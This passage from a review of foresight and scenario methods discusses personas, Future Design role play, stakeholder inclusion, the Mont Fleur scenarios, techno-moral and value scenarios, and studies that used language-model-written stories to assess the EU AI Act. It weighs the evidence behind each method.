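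A survey of 400 managers at large American and European companies, published in 2025, found that companies that did more foresight work internally also had more conversations about strategy. But the researchers could not confirm that these conversations led companies to challenge the status quo or made foresight more helpful in decisions. This matters for PLUGGY too, because the evidence for its workshops is mostly that they produced better conversations.

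Recent work on design in foresight has more often described the methods than measured their results. In *Designing Desirable Futures Through Speculative Artifacts*, Durante (2025) studied two global design studios that make objects from imagined futures to provoke discussion. Durante identifies a three-step process (augmenting, reflecting and redirecting) and six roles that the objects play in it. This could help a company decide when to commission such an object, but a case study of two studios cannot show how much the objects change a company's choices.

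Cristofaro and colleagues (2026) argue that thinking about the future does not automatically make managers more innovative. The benefit seems to depend on the mental effort they put into understanding a complex situation, judging the scenarios and working out a creative response. If so, it may matter who does the designing. PLUGGY's partners had to make the mock-ups and stories themselves, whereas the bank executives received finished drawings that they could admire without much thought. None of these studies has compared making designs with receiving them.

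## Bringing people into scenarios: personas, imagined future generations and stakeholders

Planners can bring people into scenarios by inventing personas, asking participants to speak for a future generation, or inviting stakeholders whom the decision will affect. Of these, only the stakeholders can object to what the planners have written.

### Personas

The software designer Alan Cooper made personas popular with *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum* (1999). A design team interviews and watches its users, sorts them into groups with similar goals and habits, and writes a card for each group describing an invented person, with a name, picture, age, job and a few typical remarks. The card helps keep designers from unknowingly designing for themselves. When two designers disagree about a feature, they can ask whether the person on the card would use it, though they still have to test the result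 on real people.

In *Personas in scenario building*, Pace, Bruno and Schwarz (2025) studied what happens when planners borrow the persona method. They searched two academic databases for work on both personas and the future, then removed theoretical papers and studies of products for present-day use. This left 17 case studies, on subjects such as police records, television, city transport and war. In some projects, the personas included animals, plastic bottles or an artificial intelligence.

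Personas had three roles in these projects, often more than one at a time:

- *Communication* (13 cases): a character makes a scenario easier to describe to people who did not help to write it.
- *Making sense of the future* (11 cases): participants use the character's daily life to work out what a large change, such as a new energy system, would mean in practice.
- *Imagination* (8 cases): participants who look at the future through someone else's eyes may think of possibilities they would otherwise miss.

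Communication is the most common role for personas, which fits Campos Moller's complaint that futurists often use design only to deliver scenarios they already have. The counts show what researchers used personas for but give little evidence of how well they worked, because Pace and colleagues took the roles from the case reports and did not compare scenarios with and without personas.

### Travellers in several futures

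Among the 17 cases, the study of city transport by Vallet and colleagues (2020) is a good example of combining personas with a set of scenarios. Experts drafted several futures for urban transport. The team created future travellers with different preferences, and participants explored how each would get about in each future. The resulting stories helped them work out what a service combining several kinds of transport would need to offer.

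The table shows the principle with invented travellers and only two futures.

| | Companies rent out driverless cars | The city runs more buses and bans most cars |
|---|---|---|
| A cleaner who starts work at 4.30 a.m. | Gets there, but the ride costs her first hour's pay | Cannot get there, because the first bus leaves at five |
| A retired man without a smartphone | Cannot book a car | Goes where he likes and pays in cash |
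| A father with two small children | Has to bring his own child seats | Changes buses twice with a pushchair |

Each column shows who would lose out in that future. Each row shows what one traveller needs in every future, so the cleaner's row supports providing cheap transport before five in the morning whichever future arrives. A planner's usual stress test might show only whether the transport company stays in business, and a single design scenario would fill only one cell.

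Fergnani (2019) instead proposes a separate character for each scenario, with attributes that match that world. This accounts for how people change with their surroundings. But if the traveller and the transport system both change, it is harder to tell which caused the father's difficulties.

### Data about the wrong people

Designers build personas from data about people they can meet, but planners need personas of people who will live in the future, so they have to guess part of each one. Pace and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to moving personas from design into planning.

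The hospital has this problem with Doreen Pask, who is 67 now and will be 81 in 2040. A designer who interviews today's 81-year-olds will meet people who reached retirement age at about the time smartphones became common, whereas Doreen will have carried one through the last years of her working life. Most people who are 67 today do not yet have to manage heart failure alone, so if the designer interviews them instead, they may be wrong about what they will accept when they do.

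Martin and colleagues (2021), another of the 17 cases, looked for "precursory users", people who already have needs that others will have later. For the *Kitchen Table* world, the hospital might talk to heart patients in remote villages that have already lost their nurses. Such interviews are probably the best data available, but they cover only changes that some people have already experienced.

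Planners can also derive the character from the scenario, which requires no data but risks circularity. If the team decides that people in *Doorstep* distrust sensors and then writes a Doreen who distrusts sensors, her refusal of the scale only repeats the team's assumption. A persona can surprise the team only if some of its traits come from elsewhere, such as interviews or participants who disagree.

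Most of the projects therefore wrote their personas together with citizens or other participants. In Cherry and colleagues' (2022) study of how communities might give up fossil fuels, personas brought out disputes about fairness and about who would control the new energy system. However, participants bring their own assumptions to the characters, and more powerful participants may decide which characters the group takes seriously. In Vallet's study, the experts had written the futures before any traveller entered them, so participants could explore those futures but not easily question them.

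Pace and colleagues recommend creating the personas earlier, while the scenarios are still taking shape, and including people whom planners usually overlook. They also observe that hardly anyone creates a villainous persona. The hospital might learn more about *Doorstep* from a persona who buys stolen health readings than from another well-behaved patient.

### Speaking for 2060

Future Design, a method associated with the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, uses role play instead of invented characters. Participants imagine that they live several decades in the future and speak for the people of that time, who cannot vote on decisions made now. Saijo believes that people have an inborn capacity, which he calls "futurability", to give something up for later generations and be happier for it.

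Hara and colleagues tried the method in a Japanese municipality and published the results in 2019. One group spoke for the present and another for an imaginary generation of 2060. The groups deliberated separately, then had to agree on shared priorities, and more than half of the measures they chose came from the future group. If both groups had proposed about the same number of measures, about half would be expected to come from the future group by chance, so the result may be less striking than it sounds, but it does show that the future group did not simply give way.

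Lambert, Selin and Chermack (2024), in *Futures empathy for foresight research and practice*, combined Future Design with scenario planning because each seemed to supply something the other did not handle systematically. Scenario planning deals with uncertainty, and Future Design brings in participants' own values.

### A pilot in four companies

Thomas Chermack led the pilot in the summer of 2019 with doctoral students who were learning scenario planning. About 80 chief executives, other leaders and employees from four private companies took part. Over two days, each company's group went through the usual two-by-two method and stress test. The researchers wrote scenarios that looked about five years ahead, then revised them after asking participants whether they were plausible, relevant and challenging.

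Future Design came at the end. A facilitator asked everyone to close their eyes and imagine stepping into a time machine and arriving in 2060. Participants sketched that world, described it to one another and imagined that their company was flourishing in it. They discussed what had kept the company going for so long, then returned to the five-year scenarios to see whether they had missed anything. The companies' schedules left only fifteen minutes for the exercise, although the full script needs more than twenty.

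Participants answered nine survey questions before and after the workshop. Lambert and colleagues found no overall change in how far people felt they had left the present behind, but they report small, statistically significant decreases on six questions. That count depends on a one-sided test, which looks for change in only one direction. With the more usual two-sided test, four of the decreases are significant at the 5% level.

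Lambert and colleagues suggest that the workshop may have made people judge themselves more strictly, so that the survey missed a real gain. But the two sets of questions measured different things, because participants rated beforehand whether taking a future person's perspective would be inspiring, and afterwards whether it had been. The ratings may have fallen because a fifteen-minute exercise fell short of what people had expected.

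The encouraging evidence comes from interviews with three executives at the same company. One said that some of the scenarios had seemed unrealistic for a five-year period, whereas anything seemed acceptable for 2060. Another said that without Future Design the group would not have known that its scenarios had missed things. These comments suggest a simple way to improve scenario workshops, but, as Lambert and colleagues acknowledge, a longer time horizon could have had the same effect without any role play. A group may also find omissions simply because it looks at its scenarios a second time.

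The script also fits poorly with Future Design's aim of bringing out conflicts between generations, because the facilitator told participants to speak as employees of a thriving company. This left out anyone in 2060 who lives beside the company's abandoned factory or wishes the company had closed in 2030.

### Futures empathy

Lambert and colleagues use the pilot to propose a theory of "futures empathy", the ability to relate to an imagined future as one relates to another person. They base it on an account of ordinary empathy as a double loop, in which a listener sets aside their own experience to attend to someone else, returns to it to look for a similar feeling, and then goes back to the other person to share it. In futures empathy, the participant enters a plausible future world, considers the present from there, and returns with changed ideas about both. Participants have to do this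 more than once, so a single short exercise is unlikely to be enough.

In the account of ordinary empathy, the listener has to check with the other person whether they have understood correctly, but participants cannot check with people living in 2060. A participant who imagines that her grandchildren will value quiet more than income may feel a strong connection with them and still be wrong.

Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that they propose a theory without testing it. They want researchers to develop separate measures for taking a future person's perspective and for understanding how generations depend on one another.

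### Who gets invited, and to do what

Real stakeholders, unlike personas and imagined future generations, can correct planners, at least about the present. Andersen, Hansen and Selin (2021), in *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning*, reviewed how European projects had involved stakeholders. From 198 articles published between 2003 and 2016, they kept the 30 that described both the participants and the methods in enough detail. Most of the projects concerned issues such as land, water, energy and transport.

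The most common participants were professionals who represented an organisation. Many projects also invited experts, and some invited individuals with a personal stake, such as farmers and forest owners. Planning manuals also suggest inviting "remarkable people" for their original ideas, and Wack had sought out such people too. Only five of the 30 projects reported involving citizens, and those citizens were not a cross-section of the public. In a Swiss project on mountain farming, they were mostly teachers and pastors. A Portuguese project on a river basin invited people such as the leaders of environmental and women's groups.

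Guests did different things at different stages:

| Stage | What guests may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | Start it, or suggest whom else to invite | Concerned citizens of Korneuburg in Austria began a project on their town's future |
| Scanning for change | Describe present problems and name the forces at work | Forest stakeholders in northern Sweden identified what affects forest management |
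| Setting priorities | Rank the forces, or choose the criteria for ranking | Participants in two European projects on water rated forces as low, medium or high |
| Writing | Supply material for the stories, or write them | Stakeholders had full responsibility for a set of European land-use scenarios |
| Checking | Comment on drafts, revise them or choose between them | Austrian stakeholders ranked 16 energy scenarios that researchers had written |
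| Making policy | List possible measures and rank them | Participants in the Swabian Alb in Germany ranked ways of managing the landscape |

Teams used guests most in the early stages and less when deciding what to do. Andersen and colleagues caution that this pattern may appear because academic articles dwell on how people make scenarios and neglect how they use them. If the pattern is real, guests often help describe a problem but don't help choose a solution.

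Many people invited to take part in projects did not come. One team invited 70 people to a half-day workshop, and 14 came. Another held three workshops, with 57, 9 and 20 participants. Owners of small businesses could not spare the time without pay, so officials, scientists and students were easier to recruit. In a Slovak project, about 95% of the minority participants had only a primary education, and bad experiences at earlier public meetings kept them from participating fully. One said, "they won't take our comments seriously anyway". Interviews reach people more reliably, and in one case only 2 of 40 refused, but people interviewed separately cannot argue with one another.

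Planners also have to decide how much control to give up. The stakeholders who wrote the land-use scenarios themselves felt strongly that the results were theirs. Elsewhere, local people produced stories that conflicted with scientific knowledge. Planners who respond by asking participants only to approve a finished product get what Andersen and colleagues, borrowing a phrase, call "strawman participation". None of the 30 articles mentioned an ethics protocol for involving people, although researchers often ran the process, acted as experts in it and edited the result.

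Writers on scenarios often say that policymakers who take part in a scenario project are more likely to use its results. One Swiss project found that politicians had difficulty using its scenarios, and concluded that it should have involved them from the start. That conclusion is reasonable, but it was drawn in hindsight, and nobody tested it by running the same project with the politicians included.

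### Mont Fleur

The most famous claim that taking part in scenarios changed a country's decisions comes from South Africa. In 1991, between Nelson Mandela's release from prison and the first elections open to all races, the economist Pieter le Roux was asked to organise another conference on the economy and decided to try scenarios instead. He invited 22 politicians, trade unionists, business people and academics to Mont Fleur, a conference centre near Stellenbosch. Adam Kahane of Shell led the meetings. A German political foundation, the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, and the Swiss development agency paid for them.

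Companies had already shown that scenarios could reach a large public in South Africa. *Scenarios of change in South Africa* (Galer, 2004) describes how the mining company Anglo American, with Wack as a consultant, presented a "High Road" of negotiation and a "Low Road" of decline to between 25,000 and 30,000 people. Le Roux at first wanted the opposition to answer these scenarios, but he included both sides, which gave his team a better chance of being heard by everyone.

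The team met for three days at a time in September 1991, November 1991 and March 1992. It began with 30 stories, kept nine that seemed plausible and consistent, and reduced those to four. The original newspaper supplement of 1992, reprinted in Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios*, derives the four from three questions asked in order:

1. Do the negotiations produce a settlement? If not, the white minority government carries on, and the result is *Ostrich*.
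2. Is the transition quick and decisive? If not, a weak coalition satisfies nobody, and the result is *Lame Duck*.
3. Are the new government's policies sustainable? If not, it overspends and the economy collapses, which is *Icarus*. If they are, the country grows slowly and together, which is *Flight of the Flamingos*.

Participants could discuss what might happen without committing themselves to what should happen. Mosebyane Malatsi of the radical Pan-Africanist Congress (PAC) told a story in which the Chinese army helped defeat the government, and realised while telling it that it could not happen. In *Transformative Scenario Planning* (Ethik und Militär), Kahane recalls that Malatsi later presented the scenarios to his party's leaders. One leader asked why none of the scenarios included a successful revolution. Malatsi said he could not tell a convincing story of one happening within ten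 years, and according to le Roux nobody else on the committee could either.

### Did it change anything?

Kahane reports that the PAC's leaders then debated strategy for a full day, and that the party later gave up its armed struggle and took part in the election. Malatsi thought Mont Fleur had influenced many of these changes "directly or indirectly". Two team members from the African National Congress (ANC), Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, later ran the finance ministry and the central bank. The new government was unexpectedly careful with money, and in 1999 Mboweni reassured bankers by telling them, "We are not Icarus".

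This is better evidence than most scenario projects have, because named participants held power and said afterwards that the stories had stayed with them. But it does not show that the stories caused the policy. Manuel himself said there was no straight line from one to the other, and Kahane grants that the advice matched the economic consensus of the time. Kahane also credits the government's discipline with raising annual growth from 1% to 3%, but the end of apartheid and of international sanctions must have helped. The reported audience for the team's presentations has also grown, from more than fifty groups in Global Business Network's account to more than a hundred organisations in Kahane's later one. Galer, a former scenario planner in industry, left open whether any of the South African scenarios had contributed to the change.

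Critics on the left mostly accept that the Mont Fleur exercise had influence, and object to that influence. Africa Is a Country's *The future of white South Africa* (2014) describes such exercises as a way to bring the ANC round to "dominant economic dogma". The political economist Patrick Bond, in *Social Contract Scenarios*, calls Mont Fleur a contest "rigged from the start". He thinks its real target was "Growth through Redistribution", the ANC's slogan for expanding the economy by spending on the poor.

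The structure of the set supports part of Bond's complaint, though "rigged" implies intent, which is hard to prove, and the team did include influential left-wing economists. In the third question, sustainable policies lead to inclusive growth and unsustainable ones to collapse. The set has no world in which a government spends heavily on the poor and succeeds, and none in which it balances its budget and leaves millions out of work. A party that wanted to test a cautious economic policy would have needed the second most. *Flight of the Flamingos* assumes that its strategy produces the hoped-for result, so the set could not show that strategy failing.

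Kahane would probably answer that Mont Fleur had a different purpose. He contrasts Shell's "adaptive" planning, which prepares an organisation for a future it cannot control, with "transformative" planning, in which people from a divided society use scenarios to change the future together. Transformative planning is close to Gaston Berger's *prospective*, and it makes one attractive story alongside three warnings easier to defend. It also makes the choice of participants more important, because they choose a direction as well as examine the possibilities.

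The Mont Fleur team was mixed by the standards of the time. Bond notes that only five of the 130 prominent people interviewed for another set of South African scenarios were African. But the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter in the transition, took no part, which Global Business Network counts as a failure. The team was also made up of leaders. The unemployed, whose prospects depended heavily on the choice between *Icarus* and *Flight of the Flamingos*, heard about the scenarios through the newspaper, a video and presentations.

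Hamann, Hichert and Sitas, in *Participatory scenario planning*, warn that a process that ignores differences in power can entrench them. They also say it is notoriously hard to link such projects to practical results, partly because the effects are intangible and take years to appear. In their view, the cooperation itself usually matters more than the scenarios. At Mont Fleur, participants came to understand people they had regarded as enemies, as Howard Gabriels, a former mineworkers' union official, said he had with an executive from the Chamber of Mines.

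People still use the scenarios too, at least as a vocabulary. Before the 2024 election, an article in the Mail & Guardian, the successor to the paper that first printed them, compared worries about the cost of national health insurance with the *Icarus* scenario. Opponents of the insurance can use *Icarus* as a memorable story about spending too much, but the set has no equally memorable story about a government that spends too little for supporters to use.

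## Using scenarios to explore the ethics of new technology

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma about controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The hospital from the first section could decide this week who may see the readings from Doreen's scale. Once thousands of flats have scales, and the hospital has arranged its staff, software and contracts around them, the same decision could take years.

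Ethicists who want to be heard early in a technology's development have to work without knowing what the finished products will be. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, describes two ways of doing this. Ethicists can keep to problems that will arise however the technology develops. For example, nuclear power was going to produce radioactive waste whatever the reactor design, so people could discuss waste before anyone had built a reactor. This approach is fairly safe, but it misses every problem that depends on a particular product or use. Alternatively, ethicists can forecast. They might predict that tiny particles will carry drugs to chosen parts of the body and that patients will have easy access to them, and then ask what could go wrong. Brey prefers forecasting because it brings up many more issues, though he admits that speculation about future technology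 has often been very wrong.

Some philosophers think speculating about future technologies does harm. Alfred Nordmann complained in 2007 that writers on the ethics of nanotechnology began with a hypothetical, such as "if people could enhance their brains", and soon treated it as a development that society had to respond to at once. He argued that debating such imagined developments uses up scarce attention.

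Karafyllis (2009), in *Facts or Fiction?*, points to a real case from the time when some scientists were promoting visions of a technically improved human race. The South African sprinter Oscar Pistorius, who ran on carbon-fibre legs, was trying to qualify for the 2008 Olympics. Athletics' governing body barred him in January, after German scientists found that the legs gave him a mechanical advantage. In May a sports court overturned the ban for lack of evidence. Anyone interested in the ethics of enhancing human bodies could have studied his case. Where such cases exist, it seems sensible to start with them and use scenarios for what cannot be learned from them.

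### Morals that change with technology

Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2010), in *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, observe that most methods for anticipating the effects of technology deal with "hard" impacts, which are measurable effects such as those on health, safety and the environment. They are more interested in "soft" impacts, which are changes in who is responsible for what, in moral norms and in how people see themselves. Soft impacts are difficult for ethicists because they can alter the standards by which people will later judge the technology.

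*What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* gives the example of offering a guest a cigarette, which was considerate in the 1960s but can now seem inappropriate. People still think they should care for guests, but they have changed their minds about what that involves. The example illustrates moral change better than it illustrates technology causing it, since cigarettes changed much less than medical knowledge did. Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors use cases with a clearer technical cause, including the contraceptive pill, the early pregnancy test and brain death. Once ventilators could keep a heart beating in a body whose brain had stopped working, doctors had to decide whether that patient was alive, a question earlier doctors had seldom faced.

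A project description from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, lists three faults in earlier scenarios about technology. Technologists usually supplied the assessments, so the moral and social parts were haphazard. The scenarios also described futures without disputes, and they treated people's moral beliefs as fixed, as if technology could not affect them.

### Building a techno-moral scenario

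A techno-moral scenario is a story about how a technology and people's moral beliefs might change each other. Boenink and colleagues develop these scenarios in three steps. Their worked example, set in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030, concerns biomedical nanotechnology and the rules for medical experiments on people.

1. *Sketch the moral landscape.* The writers describe the technology and the beliefs, practices and regulations that it touches, sometimes with their history. For medical experiments, these include the requirement that people give informed consent before taking part.
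2. *Generate controversies.* The writers draw on a catalogue of arguments from past disputes over new technology, which Swierstra and Arie Rip published in 2007. They list what the technology's supporters promise, then the likely objections, such as that it will not work, violates rights, does harm, benefits only some people or makes life worse. They add the replies to each objection and the answers to the replies.
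3. *Reach closure.* The writers judge which resolution of the dispute is most plausible, and work out what people would then believe and what the rules would be.

In the Dutch scenario, developments in molecular medicine change how society conducts medical experiments on people. The subject suits the scenario method because molecular medicine makes it harder to tell treatment from research, a distinction that rules on experiments rely on. When treatment depends on comparing molecules from thousands of patients, doctors learn something from everyone they treat.

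The hospital could do the same exercise with Doreen's scale. At present, a patient who refuses monitoring is exercising a right. The hospital promises that the scale will prevent emergencies, and critics call it spying. When the hospital replies that patients can switch it off, the critics answer that people will blame a patient who does so and then collapses. Suppose the two sides agree to keep the scale voluntary and record refusals in the patient's notes. By 2040 Doreen's neighbours might see her refusal much as they would see driving without a seat belt. The claims analysis described earlier would probably miss this effect, because it lists a feature's effects on users in today's conditions, and this one appears only after people have got used to the scale.

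Brey objects that the method predicts moral debate but does not judge it. Such a prediction leaves out problems that people never notice because the technology is too complicated or hidden, and it includes disputes that rest on misunderstandings. He thinks ethicists should identify the issues that matter, whether or not the public is likely to take them up. His objection applies to the story in which the neighbours blame Doreen, since the story can be plausible without giving any reason to think she deserves the blame.

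Moral change also makes it hard to choose a standard for the judgement Brey wants. If the hospital judges the scale by today's values, it may impose a morality that the patients of 2040 have good reasons to give up. If it judges by the values of 2040, it relies on values that the scale helped to form. Boenink and colleagues don't need to settle this, because they want scenarios to widen public and political discussion and leave the verdict to the participants. But the ethical judgement then depends on whether that discussion takes place and who takes part.

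The same three researchers, Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink, have used the approach elsewhere. *Exploring Techno-Moral Change* (2009) considers a pill against obesity, and *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality* considers screening people for genetic susceptibility to common diseases. Millions of people have since taken effective weight-loss drugs, so researchers could now compare the arguments imagined in the obesity scenario with the ones people have actually made, a check that few scenarios allow.

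### Several moral futures

The last step of the method picks the most plausible outcome and so produces one future, whereas planners would want several. This is odd, because ethicists who write such scenarios know that the idea comes from planning. *Assessing the Sociocultural Impacts of Emerging Molecular Technologies for the Early Diagnosis*, an article on tests for Alzheimer's disease, traces the scenarios to business strategy, particularly at Shell. It calls them "controlled speculation" because their writers base them on history and on how the people concerned respond to the technology. The influence of planning is much clearer here than any link between planners and designers in the 1960s.

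A Dutch project on heritable changes to the DNA of human embryos combined the two approaches. The Rathenau Instituut (2020), which studies the social effects of technology, describes four techno-moral scenarios built on two uncertainties: how far the technology advances, and the culture surrounding reproduction and pregnancy. One scenario is about preventing disease, and another is about altering heritable DNA in a "free reproduction market". The team drew on a workshop with experts and two focus groups with non-experts. The science website NEMO Kennislink then turned the scenarios into animations for public discussion.

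A planner would recognise the use of two uncertainties but might not have thought of making attitudes to pregnancy one of them. This choice is useful for a parliament because the same laboratory technique could be a medical treatment in one scenario and a consumer product in another. A law that allows embryo editing "for health" might be adequate where doctors decide what counts as a disease but nearly useless where clinics compete for customers.

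*Researching the future*, a 2023 study, also produced four scenarios about human genome editing, based on the views of experts. It gave social values, economic pressures and regulation the same weight as the technology. By the researchers' own assessment, this discouraged people from taking any one path of development for granted, which is an advantage over a single story. However, experts who disagree about many things can still share assumptions that patients would question.

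### A public hearing at Google

Companies have used techno-moral scenarios with the people who build technology. *Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise for product and engineering teams at Google, where five of the six authors work.

In one exercise, a facilitator reads a story set in 2034. A company in Dublin, backed by the United Nations, has learned to move rain clouds by changing air pressure, and it ends a drought in a country called Dryland. Six weeks later, the rain has washed away topsoil there, an area to the south-east is getting far less rain, and farmers in neighbouring Beeland are losing their honeybees. Participants play the farmers, environmental activists, journalists, the company's engineers or a UN spokesperson. They prepare short statements and questions, hold a mock public hearing, and discuss what each party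 owed the others.

The technology is fictional so that engineers can look at their own situation from a distance. An engineer who would defend a real product against criticism may be franker about a fictional one. But the engineers then have to work out for themselves how the story applies to their product, and a team could enjoy the hearing without doing so.

The story also reflects its writers' view of how technology goes wrong, in which a well-meaning company is surprised by how complicated systems behave. Keeling and colleagues raise the danger that developers might misuse their power, but only in the notes that facilitators use afterwards. A story in which the company sold rain to the highest bidder would lead to a different hearing. Software engineers also play the farmers. The discussion guide suggests asking whether participants did justice to their roles, but no actual farmers take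 part, so nobody present can say for certain.

### Value scenarios

Lisa Nathan, Predrag Klasnja and Batya Friedman proposed value scenarios in 2007, extending the scenario-based design of Rosson and Carroll. An ordinary design scenario usually shows a product working well soon after its launch. A value scenario describes what happens when very many people have the product, after years of use, and what happens to people who never use it, whom Friedman and her colleagues call indirect stakeholders. It also has to show which values the product supports and which it damages.

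Czeskis and colleagues wrote roughly twenty value scenarios in 2010 while studying how parents might use mobile phones to watch over their teenagers. One is about Paul, a widower who trusts his 14-year-old son, Ben. A coworker's husband has secretly put an app on their daughter's phone that lets them read her messages and listen through the microphone. The coworker tells Paul that any parent who doesn't do the same is negligent. He is appalled, but after hearing enough of her stories he installs it. For months the app shows that Ben has been telling the truth. Paul also learns things about Ben's best friend, Jon, that Jon's parents probably don't know, and wonders whether he should tell them. Then Ben catches him looking at the screen, throws the phone away and stops talking to him.

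Each extension of the ordinary design scenario adds something to this story. The story includes Jon, an indirect stakeholder whom nobody asked. It shows the pressure on Paul, which exists only because other parents already use the app and so could not have appeared in a story about the first customer. It also covers the months that the damage takes. But the designers chose the ending, and if they had written that Paul discovered Ben was in danger, a reader would have formed a different opinion of the app.

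One remedy is to let the people concerned write the stories. In 2011 Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people, and the service providers and police officers who deal with them, to write about how a mobile phone could help keep a homeless young person safe. One young man wrote that he would record police officers who harassed him. A young woman wrote that holding a phone to her ear while hitchhiking made dangerous drivers less likely to stop, which would be true even if the phone did not work. Another young man thought phones did not keep people safe, because someone who reported a crime might later be beaten for informing.

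Two years later Yoo and colleagues asked members of these groups to build paper models of a safer phone. Each participant then picked one of eleven of the earlier stories and decided whether the model needed changing in light of it. This resembles a planner's stress test, except that the scenarios vary with people's lives rather than with uncertainties about the future.

### What computing researchers use scenarios for

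*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews how computing researchers use scenarios to think about the effects of emerging technology. The reviewers searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in the field, for articles published between January 2015 and January 2025. They kept 119 of the 555 records after reading the abstracts, and 59 after reading the full articles. Many of the rejected papers used "scenario" in another sense, such as a set of road conditions for testing a driverless car.

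The 59 papers include 40 from the years 2022 to 2024, compared with an average of about two a year from 2015 to 2020. The largest group, 21 papers, is about artificial intelligence. Barnett and colleagues sorted all 59 by their main purpose:

| Purpose | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out stakeholders' needs and values | 22 | Journalists considered software for detecting deepfakes through a game in the style of Dungeons and Dragons |
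| Helping marginalised groups to imagine technology | 12 | An indigenous community in Namibia and Angola discussed green energy on group walks |
| Provoking ethical reflection | 10 | Computing students discussed ethics with the help of the television series *Black Mirror* |
| Anticipating threats and risks | 10 | Software developers looked for security threats in a role-playing game |
| Exploring reactions to novel technology | 5 | Researchers considered a contraceptive implant with a microchip |

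In one of the papers, people filled in "model cards", which document how a machine-learning system performs. The exercise made them think about the ethics of their decisions, but they wrote down only the decisions they considered ethical. A company that keeps only the finished documents would therefore get too favourable a picture of the discussion.

Barnett and colleagues also graded how much say the participants had. In 21 papers, researchers only consulted people, for example by asking them to rate a finished story, and in 19 of these papers experts alone wrote the stories. In 13 papers, participants could alter what the researchers had started, and in 17 they helped create the scenarios but did not have equal authority. Only five papers gave participants control of the process, and three involved only the authors. Barnett and colleagues calculate that non-experts played a crucial part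 in 64% of the papers. The figure falls to 47% without the papers in which non-experts only evaluated stories that experts had written.

It matters who writes scenarios because they "are always selective and political", as Cynthia Selin says in a passage quoted by Barnett and colleagues. Christina Harrington and Tawanna Dillahunt, who imagined futures together with young Black adults, point out that well-known technology scenarios centre on affluent white people in rich countries. When other people write scenarios too, the stories reflect a wider range of values, though each still reflects the values of its writers.

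None of the five purposes is to test a decision against several possible futures, the main use of scenarios in planning. Barnett and colleagues contrast computing with business, where scenarios guide strategy, and with the governance of technology, where they help develop and test policies. Computing researchers mostly want to know how to improve the technology. Barnett and colleagues recommend more work on regulation and policy. Their search may exaggerate the gap, since it covered only one computing library and did not include the term "scenario planning". It also left out "design fiction" and "value scenario", so the count for ethical reflection may be too low.

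### Stories about a rule for artificial intelligence

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, who also co-wrote the review, tried such policy work themselves in 2024. They studied the part of the European Union's AI Act that requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated material. A large language model wrote pairs of stories about harms from AI in the media, one story without the rule and one with it. People then rated the stories for qualities such as severity and plausibility. Their ratings implied that the rule would reduce harms to work and well-being but do little about harms to security and social cohesion.

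For a follow-up study in 2025, *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, the three of them and Natali Helberger used the stories to explain possible harms to members of the public, who then considered what should be done and who should do it. The results include fact sheets for policymakers that summarise actions for different parties and how important the participants considered those actions.

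Language models make it easy to change one condition in a story, such as a law, and keep the rest the same. A human team would struggle to do that hundreds of times. But in the 2024 study, the model also generated how well the rule worked when it wrote the second story of each pair. The ratings therefore measure how people judged the model's predictions, and a model that overestimated the effect of warning labels would have made the law look better. The 2025 study has less of this problem because it uses the stories to start a discussion and takes the proposals from people.

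### Pictures of 2040 for the British government

In 2015 the Government Office for Science, which later published the planning manual used in the first section, sponsored three workshops on the future of an ageing population. Voss, Revell and Pickard, who ran the workshops, write in *Speculative Design and the Future of an Ageing Population* (2015) that they believe this was the first active use of speculative design, a close relative of design fiction, in British policymaking.

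Participants discussed six digital images of 2040, made for the cities that hosted the workshops. In Swansea, where many people work in call centres, three images about work showed a home, a call centre and a robot repair shop. Leicester had one street scene about services. Manchester had two versions of a transport system, one under public control and one under private control.

Coloured cards guided the discussion: green for what people liked in the image, red for what they disliked, blue for gut feelings, yellow for what they would change in their own lives if this future were coming, and purple for what they would want governments and companies to change. Without the cards, people tended to look for faults. The cards also brought out disagreements that a vote for or against the image would have hidden. A younger participant found the serviced tower blocks in the Leicester picture prison-like,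 while a retired one saw a pleasant place to downsize to.

The number of images mattered too. In Swansea, people were tired by the third. In Leicester, they discussed their one image in depth but asked for another to compare it with. The Manchester pair worked well because participants could see which differences came from the form of government. The pair was in effect a set of two scenarios, and participants with no training in planning arrived at planners' usual reason for having more than one.

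People also saw meanings in the images that nobody had intended. The designers had left out human figures to avoid stereotypes of old people, and every group complained that the scenes looked empty and unfriendly, or even under sinister control. Some people wondered what the lack of rain in Manchester implied about climate change, but it was missing only because rain is difficult to draw convincingly. Designers who examine their own values may still not foresee how an audience will interpret a picture.

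Voss and colleagues judged that the workshops went extremely well, but they do not trace any effect on policy in their report on techniques. Many participants were over 60, and some were reluctant to think about life in 2040. When participants brought up current matters such as the price of parking in the high street, the facilitators steered the discussion back to the future, for example to who would have access to driverless transport. This is a small example of what Nordmann complained about. The price of parking may determine whether a retired person with a bad hip can get to the shops this week. The session was short, so the facilitators had a reason to keep it focused on 2040, but they could have written the complaint down and passed it to the council before returning to the picture.
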